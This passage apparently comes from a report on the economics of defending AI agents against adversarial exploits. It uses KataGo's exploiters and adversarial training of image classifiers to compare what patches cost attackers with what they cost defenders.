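An owner who fixes a weakness reduces the number of times an attacker can use it, but the fix can also weaken the agent. In KataGo, a rule against early passing stopped the passing exploiter and weakened the program only slightly. Against the unpatched version, the patched one won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits.

The attackers then had to find a new exploit. Wang and colleagues trained the passing exploiter in 20.4 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor. The cyclic exploiter took the equivalent of about 2,200 days, although an earlier version that did nearly as well had taken about 1,200. If a V100 costs $1 an hour to rent, the cost of training rose from about $490 to between $29,000 and $53,000. The patch wasn't responsible for the whole increase, since the new exploiter could also beat KataGo when KataGo used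 search.

The developers later retrained KataGo on cyclic positions, though these made up only a tiny part of its training. The attackers then needed roughly $26,000 of further computing, priced at the same rate, to bring their win rate back up to 47%. Retraining made the attack more expensive but didn't remove the weakness.

Training an image classifier to resist transferred attacks can make it less accurate for honest users. Chen and colleagues tried this defence because their detector can't notice an attack prepared entirely on a surrogate model. They used ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on pictures altered to fool other models. The success rate of one simple transferred attack fell from 73.8% to 14.4%, and that of a stronger one from 59.1% to 16.4%. But the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures nearly doubled, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

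The speed of a fix matters as much as its quality. KataGo's developers took five months to produce a retrained network that largely resisted the original exploiter. Suppose an attacker had spent $53,000 on that exploiter and could play 2,300 games a month with it, about as many as it played on the Go server KGS. To recover the cost before the fix arrived, the attacker would have to earn about $4.60 per game over five months, or about $23 per game if the fix had taken one month.

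Wang and colleagues also published their exploit, so the developers could train against it. A secret exploiter that won only occasionally might have remained useful for much longer. To stop it sooner, the agent's owner has to notice suspicious losses and keep records of the games, because retraining requires examples of the positions in which the agent failed.
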